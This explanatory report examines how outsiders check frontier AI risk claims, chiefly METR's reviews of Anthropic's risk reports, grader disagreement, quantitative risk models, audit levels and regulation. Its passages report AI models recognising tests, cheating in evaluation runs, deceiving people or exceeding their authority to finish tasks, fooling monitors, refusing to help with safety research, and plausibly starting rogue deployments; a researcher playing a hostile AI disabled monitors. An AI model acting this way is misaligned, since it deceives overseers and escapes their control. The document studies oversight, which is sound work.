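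Other sections of the same report rely on other kinds of evidence. The sabotage section covers whether Claude might undermine Anthropic's work of its own accord, so it draws on tests of the model's tendencies. The section on automated research relies heavily on staff opinion. A score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would have let Anthropic rule out that Opus 4.6 matched a junior researcher, but the model scored 0.613. The company therefore asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could probably replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought so. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its verdict of "very low".

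### Which check suits which part

Most parts of the argument allow some kind of independent check, but the kind and the access it needs vary a great deal.

| Part | Where numbers enter | Most useful check | Access needed | Why honest teams could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Hardly anywhere | Review or independent assessment | The whole argument, including redacted parts | Ideas about who would attack and how |
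| Capability evaluations | Scores and thresholds | Replication | The tasks, scoring rules and a model without safeguards | Elicitation, number of attempts, graders, model version |
| Human study | Scores, ratio, margin of error | Recomputation, then replication | Raw scores, then the model and new volunteers | Volunteers, time allowed, graders |
| Safeguards | Days with a jailbreak, time to fix one | New attacks, and recomputation from logs | The live system, its logs and the list of exempt users | Attackers' skill and persistence |
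| The model's tendencies | Rates of bad behaviour in tests | Replication with new scenarios | The model's written reasoning | Choice of scenario, whether the model recognises a test |
| Expert or staff judgement | Survey answers | The same questions to a second group | The same briefing, and people who know the model | Choice of people, wording of the question |
| Verdict | Nowhere | Independent assessment | All of the above | The weight of each part, the meaning of "very low" |

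The number of attempts can change a score dramatically. Suppose a model completes a task 40 per cent of the time. If a team lets it try five times and keeps the best result, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.4)^5 ≈ 0.92

Two teams could therefore honestly report 40 and 92 per cent for the same model and task. Anthropic scored its two long virology tasks on the best of five attempts, which is the right choice for a dangerous ability because an attacker can also try again.

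A model that recognises a test is harder to evaluate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. When asked, two Claude models could tell these tests from real use. The institute counts its results as initial evidence that one of them, a preview of Opus 4.5, had no tendency to sabotage. But it warns that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. A second team that reran the same scenarios would have the same problem, so it would do better to write new ones.

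Some mistakes can be found only by comparing the published argument with the company's own records. Three days after the date of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a correction clarifying that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. A reviewer with the test records could have caught this without running any tests.

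A more serious gap was in which traffic the filters covered. In February, Anthropic listed users exempt from the filters, including up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, users of its government product and a few hundred others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the filters had also been off for contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. More hackers would not have found this, because the bounty tests whether the filters work when they are on, and finding it required comparing the traffic with the list of exemptions.

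### How much evaluators disagree

Little public evidence shows how much two organisations' results differ when they run the same dangerous-capability test on the same model. The closest evidence comes from a series of joint exercises by government AI institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published exercises, the latest from July 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that third exercise. One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI models worked as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and each faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send someone's money to a stranger. Two other models and people from the institutes graded the agents'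 behaviour.

The better AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23 to 41 per cent. For example, the AI graders passed some agents that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, while the humans failed these agents. In one case the AI graders classed moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

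Disagreement on that scale can change the result because the AI graders were usually more lenient. Human graders passed the better agent on about 46 per cent of tasks. Suppose an AI grader disagreed with them on 25 per cent of tasks, passing the agent on 20 per cent and failing it on 5 per cent. The agent's pass rate would then be about 61 per cent. A developer using the AI grader and an outside team using human graders would get results about 15 percentage points apart for the same agent.

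Human graders also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Chance affects the results too. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is about 8 points either way, and each main result came from a single run. The Korean institute tested one source of chance, the setting that controls how random an agent's answers are. It ran an agent five times at each of 11 settings and found no significant difference between them.

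These figures don't measure how much nine separate replications would differ, because Singapore's institute ran the main tests in this half of the exercise, while the others helped translate the tasks and grade the results. The participants set out to study methods, not to check a developer's claim. Their work does show that the choice of grader alone can change results by more than many of the differences people use such tests to detect.

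Studies of how much a model helps people are just as hard to compare. Anthropic's planning trial gave a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used the leading models from about the same time, gave a best estimate of about 1.4. Both results could be correct, because writing a convincing plan is different from doing the laboratory work.

### Multiplying the steps of an attack

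Some researchers are trying to replace phrases like "very low" with calculations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes a small set of publications as the foundation of this work. The most detailed application is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each calculates

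expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so P(success) is itself a product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

For example, suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year, an attack has six steps that each succeed 70 per cent of the time, and a success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is

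200 × 5 × 0.7^6 × $500,000 ≈ $59 million

If AI modestly raises the chance of success at each step, to 80 per cent, the total damage more than doubles to $131 million.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using case studies and intelligence on past attacks. Then they asked how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given problem from a standard test of hacking skill. No data measure this directly, so for one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms, they used a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

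The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers. Some estimates were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having ignored that value, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The average of the simulated totals was higher than three-quarters of them, so it depended heavily on a few extreme cases. Two panels could easily agree about a typical year and still disagree about the average, which is the figure a regulator would probably want.

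The team also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Multiplication explains how moderate disagreements produce such a gap. If one panel's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each 70 per cent below another's, its total is

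0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

of the other's, or 37 times lower, even if the two agree about every step of the attack.

For the other eight kinds of attack, the estimates came only from the simulated experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values. Two of the nine risk models implied that the AI of late 2025 *reduced* the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges being narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the average. Repeating the calculation would reproduce the drop, so a reviewer would be more likely to find the cause by asking why better tools should help the victims.

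Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are more immediately useful for showing where people disagree. If one expert expects AI to bring in many more attackers and another does not, they can look for evidence on that point. They could not do that if one had just written "low" and the other "moderate".

Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is meant to cover both, but its method has been tested mostly on cyberattacks. Even for cyberattacks, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists scarce data and rapid change among the main difficulties. Biological attacks have been rare and their casualties limited, so almost every factor in a risk estimate for a catastrophic one would be an expert's guess. The result could easily be uncertain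 by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Whether there is anything to replicate

A sceptic could object that calls for replication misunderstand what a risk report is. People at Anthropic read the evidence, including the figures 0.89, 2.53 and "one day in 5 to 10", and judged the risk "very low" without using a formula. A second group could read the same evidence and make its own judgement, but that would be one more opinion. Even in the quantitative models, most of the numbers multiplied together are opinions.

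Nobody can recompute the last step, the overall verdict, because no one calculated it, and its wording is too vague for a close comparison. In a June system card, Anthropic described its overall assessment of alignment risk as "low" and mentioned that the general release of Claude Fable 5 had opened new pathways to harm. In July, it wrote that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". Anthropic may have had good reasons for both phrases, but a reader can't tell whether its estimate had changed. Most companies also don't give a limit to compare such phrases with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies, and all twelve got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

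But a second panel could repeat the judgement by estimating the probability of a specified harm from the same evidence, without seeing the developer's verdict. If the panelists' answers ranged from one in a thousand to one in a million, the developer's "very low" would obscure a serious disagreement. If the answers were close together, that would be mildly reassuring, though both groups might share a mistaken idea of how attackers work. The reactor specialists who estimated human error could sometimes compare their answers with what real crews did. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so a second panel can show how much experts disagree but not how accurate their estimates are.

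Outsiders can also rerun the tests that determine the verdict, which may not be the ones with the most precise numbers. For Opus 4.6, a new attempt to break the filters could have affected the verdict a great deal, while repeating the virology test would have changed little because Anthropic already treated the model as possibly dangerous.

The same goes for the assumption that attackers need help over weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone, and it has no confident view on whether that would work. If it did, even a jailbreak that lasted one day could be dangerous. Researchers could test part of this judgement by giving novices a long, harmless laboratory project, letting half of them use a model for one day and the other half throughout, and comparing how many in each group finish.

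### Are the most important claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that frontier AI has an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They support this with a table of five kinds of claim. A result on a standard image-recognition test is at the top, and they rate it highly reproducible because anyone can get the code and data. Safety tests for which companies publish only a summary score are in the middle. Conclusions about a model's overall risk are at the bottom, and they put the reproducibility of these at "near zero".

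These ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they did not test by trying to reproduce a sample of each kind of claim. Their main statistic is the average score on an index of companies' openness, which was 40 out of 100 in 2025. It shows that companies disclose too little for outsiders to check them easily, but an average for whole companies can't show that they are more secretive about more important claims.

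The February report fits their ranking fairly well, though a single report barely tests it. An outsider with the questions and access to the model could repeat the virology test in an afternoon. Repeating the planning trial would require new volunteers and a model without safeguards. Checking the claims about jailbreaks requires company logs and passages that Anthropic has redacted, and the verdict can't be rerun. They say such verdicts have "no traceable methodology", which is too harsh here, because a reader can follow most of the argument and say where it is weak.

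They also show that important claims attract more outside attention. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the British institute tested the model's hacking abilities and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, published an analysis. Ordinary benchmark results seldom get that much attention. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and relied largely on internal methods, so outsiders still could not reproduce its safety claims.

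They put too much faith in reproduction when they call it the standard way to find measurement errors. In one study they cite, models gave dishonest answers that fooled every tested monitor that looked only at the models' output. A second team using the same monitors would have been fooled too.

Secrecy only partly explains why some parts of a risk estimate are harder to repeat than others. A benchmark score is easy to reproduce because it records only how many questions a model got right. A verdict on risk also depends on who might attack, what they would need and how long the safeguards would hold. If Anthropic published every prompt, log and score, outsiders could repeat far more of its tests, but they would still have to decide whether the results justify calling the risk "very low".

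## What outside checking frontier models get in 2026

Outsiders have tried to judge whether Anthropic's evidence justifies describing risks with words like "very low". Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit METR published five reviews of the company's risk reports. METR has also tested models itself and made one assessment of its own covering four companies.

### The October 2025 pilot

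Anthropic's first report of this kind was about *sabotage*, meaning harmful things Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might do of its own accord that could contribute to a later catastrophe. The company called the risk very low but not negligible. It went through nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

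According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about its abilities. They also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm each one.

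One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic reads for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing about such intentions, the model may stop writing about them but keep them. Anthropic first said the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's follow-up question was enough to find this mistake without a new test, because the people it asked could look up the answer.

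The reviewers took much on trust. They wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed, but by the time of writing they had interviewed only one, who said nothing substantially different. They also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors. Those estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with examples of misbehaviour that METR had collected, but decided against it because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

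METR agreed that the risk was low and mostly agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to behave well in tests, or to conceal a motive, without needing to write anything down. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, and Anthropic fixed some of the problems between the two versions.

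The review is dated 28 October 2025, a little over five months after Opus 4 went on sale on 22 May and 12 weeks after Opus 4.1 did.

### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from its own release

The next review was quicker. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and sent METR a draft sabotage report six days later. METR returned its comments on 25 February, received a revised report on 3 March and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

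For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers settled an objection. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, but said that people had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR downgraded its objection because of this account.

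Anthropic also told the reviewers that one published experiment had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse on it than reported. The published result had suggested that the model was good at concealing side tasks. METR sensibly became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

METR had two major disagreements with the report. First, it thought the model could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring the two models' abilities for another purpose, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked both in the same way. Second, it thought Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence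 was the survey of 16 employees.

After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. It remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. But it agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

That agreement was partly based on events after the release. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, so a reviewer then would have had less reason to agree.

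### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's February risk report relied mainly on the same survey for its section on automated research. METR began reviewing that section on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, 13 weeks after the model's release. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

Anthropic asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior researcher. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, the company could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

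Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Three thought such a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR stated in its March review that all five had changed their answers, apparently because it relied on Anthropic's account. It learned from the company only during its second review of the survey that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was that 15 people answered below 50 per cent, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

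The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the risk level the company hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubts that staff can judge such things well even with neutral wording. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

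METR also objected to the threshold itself. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, research might speed up enormously without being fully automated.

METR (2026) concluded that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of automated research, supported that rating. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, METR found that the argument failed, then judged from other evidence that catastrophe was still very unlikely. A failed argument would be more worrying for a new model, because there would be less other evidence.

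METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It lacks expertise in those subjects.

Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews but did not. The only change it obtained was a vaguer description of how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would at least have noticed if the review never appeared. METR still wanted to limit the company's rights to redacting sensitive information. That is reasonable, because a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

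### Later reviews, with more access and more redactions

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, on 14 August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, could have requested an external review but had not.

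METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". The review appeared on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not.

METR had much more information for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. Unlike Anthropic, though, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

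*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of the August report differed. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This small recomputation showed that the public statement, though true, had left out how close the figure was to two.

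On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

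They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure, an index of test scores, gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. As in the reactor exercises, the analyst's choices mattered about as much as the data, so an analyst who reported only one interval would have understated the uncertainty.

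The public can see little of the evidence behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. That is a real improvement on a veto, but readers now have to trust METR much as METR had to trust Anthropic in 2025.

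### Four companies, one outside judgement

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined a question of its own, whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start and sustain a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May.

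For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. The report groups the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

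METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it. Agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

When assessing agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and looked more at real incidents and at what training rewards (*Progress Report*, 2026). Anthropic's sabotage reports had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, so a model that recognised tests would mislead METR less than it would mislead Anthropic. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme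 steps to gain lasting power.

On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

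METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. For instance, they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust in the coming months. It gave no probability, but its conclusion is easier to test than "very low" because METR specified what the agents could and could not do.

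The companies had no right to approve the report, which gave METR more freedom than in its earlier reviews. But each could redact its own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding.

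METR admits that its need for good relations with AI companies affected its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented under the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than checking each model at its public release. That makes sense for a danger that can arise during internal use, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. It would do less to address public misuse of a model after release.

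### Tests before release

Some outside checks happen before a model is released, and they mostly test what the model can do. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR called the work preliminary and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

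METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 on similar terms. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR published these observations on 9 November, after finishing its much longer study inside the company, and referred readers to that study instead. METR has also tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

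Government institutes do similar work. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development before their releases in late 2024, and described the findings as preliminary. The American body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British one is the AI Security Institute, whose sabotage tests and work on Mythos Preview were discussed in the last section. Both can draw on government specialists in weapons and hacking, so they are better placed than METR to check those parts of a risk estimate.

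Developers use such results. In its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic cited the British institute's experience with earlier models, which had often refused to help with AI safety research. But an institute can find that a model is good at hacking without judging whether the developer's safeguards make the model safe to release.

### The kind of check that is missing

| Check | Kind | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
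| METR on Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 | Review | Five weeks to five months after release |
| METR on the August 2026 report | Review, with one small recomputation | 10 to 12 weeks after the report |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | Independent assessment of one input, mostly from the company's data | One week after the work ended |
| Frontier Risk Report | Independent assessment | Nine weeks after the period it covers |
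| Tests by METR and government institutes | Independent assessment of a model's abilities | Testing takes place before release |

Replication is the rarest kind of outside check. Outsiders did not repeat any of the developer's own tests in these cases. For instance, none of them recruited new volunteers to rerun Anthropic's trial of planning a biological attack. Evaluators with ten days and a new model understandably prefer their own tasks, which can reveal things the developer did not look for. But if their result differs from the developer's, nobody can tell whether the difference came from the model, the task or the elicitation.

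Recomputation is almost as rare, and that is harder to excuse, because it needs only the company's records and some time.

Developers promise little replication either. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety policies, scoring each on whether outsiders would replicate the company's tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards.

| Company | Tests of abilities | Tests of safeguards |
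|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, G42 | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver, Nvidia | 0% | 0% |

The median score is 10 per cent for abilities and zero for safeguards, and even these scores overstate how much replication happens. A company could earn credit by hiring outsiders to do the original testing, which would leave no company results to replicate. Anthropic scored 50 per cent for safeguards because it committed to sharing its evaluation materials publicly, which makes replication possible but doesn't ensure that anyone will do it.

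Stelling and colleagues scored the written policies of twelve companies, and all twelve got zero for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Companies can do better in practice than their policies require. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave up the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, though none had committed to anything similar in its policies. Because they did this voluntarily, they can also stop doing it.

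### What the rules require

California's SB 53 does not require any of the four checks. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A statement that a company "may" consult outsiders gives a court little to enforce.

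Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to describe their use of outside assessments but does not require a review, a rerun of any test or a separate risk estimate.

The European Union asks for more. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose models. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The outsiders may repeat the developer's tests or use their own, so the result can be either a replication or an independent assessment of the model's abilities. The code does not call for a second estimate of the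 overall risk.

Developers also send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can review them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model itself. Such an evaluation is the closest equivalent in AI to the nuclear regulator's confirmatory analysis, and both are done at the regulator's discretion.

The newest American commitment is the White House accord, a set of voluntary promises companies signed with President Trump in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors first. An audit of internal controls would be a kind of review. It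 could establish that a company followed its own procedures, such as surveying its staff before a release, without testing whether 16 answers were enough to support "very low".

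## What a standard for frontier AI could require

None of these laws and promises settles how much of a risk estimate outsiders must redo. Researchers have proposed two scales that make the question easier to answer. One grades audits by depth, and the other limits what a developer may conclude from evidence outsiders can't see.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

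| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Little, because auditors mostly take the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, unredacted safety arguments, and staff in several departments | Catches carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
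| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, including the models' internal workings and training data | Catches most concealment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and whatever unannounced inspections turn up | Designed to catch deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those that have built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year.

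AAL-2 is the first level to include replication. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests to confirm that it ran them as described, and they check that the model they tested is the one in use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. A company determined to cheat in that way could still fool an AAL-2 audit.

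Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an audit can be right about a well-guarded public chatbot and miss an internal model with far wider permissions. Their four-level scale mostly measures how little the auditors have to trust the company, but even an honest company can overlook a kind of attacker. Deeper access would help auditors notice this, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods. However, none of the four levels, as described, requires a second risk estimate made before the auditors have seen the company's. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

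### Claims that nobody outside can check

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by who can see the evidence. Their rules for conference papers could apply to risk reports too.

One proposal, "right-scaling" the claim, would limit what a developer may conclude from a test according to who can check it. In the public tier, anyone can rerun the test, and the developer may draw ordinary conclusions from it. In the controlled tier, only a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine the material, and the conclusions may be strong but must be qualified. In the restricted tier, not even a confidential panel can see the material, so the developer may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

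Their worked example is an invented paper about a model's answers to 2,400 secret prompts on weapons. A panel accepts the claim that the model stays below a danger threshold, but with three caveats. Nobody tested the model as an agent, nobody checked whether it recognised that it was being tested, and the AI judge that scored the answers disagreed with human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample. The invented paper does not account for this disagreement. If the judge had marked 3 per cent of all the answers as dangerous, and every disagreement was a dangerous answer it had missed, the true figure would be 11 per cent.

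Right-scaling doesn't require developers to reveal secrets, but weakening a claim doesn't delay a release. A developer could write "our confidential tests found no sign of danger", which claims very little, and deploy the model the same day. The rule affects deployment only if whoever approves the release treats a claim that nobody can check as missing evidence.

### How much checking to demand

Some people want a separate assessment before any release that could contribute to a catastrophe. That assessment could reveal a flaw in the developer's argument, such as an overlooked threat, in time to prevent the harm.

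Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis came close to this position in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would share models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Frontier models would later have to pass its assessment, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the plan "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems.

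In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory and to have models examined more before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Senator Mark Warner's bill would have required companies to give the government access to their most advanced models. But according to the law firm King & Spalding, the government could not have refused a release or ordered a company to fix anything. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked the bill. All of these proposals concern testing or auditing, and none would clearly require a second estimate of the overall risk.

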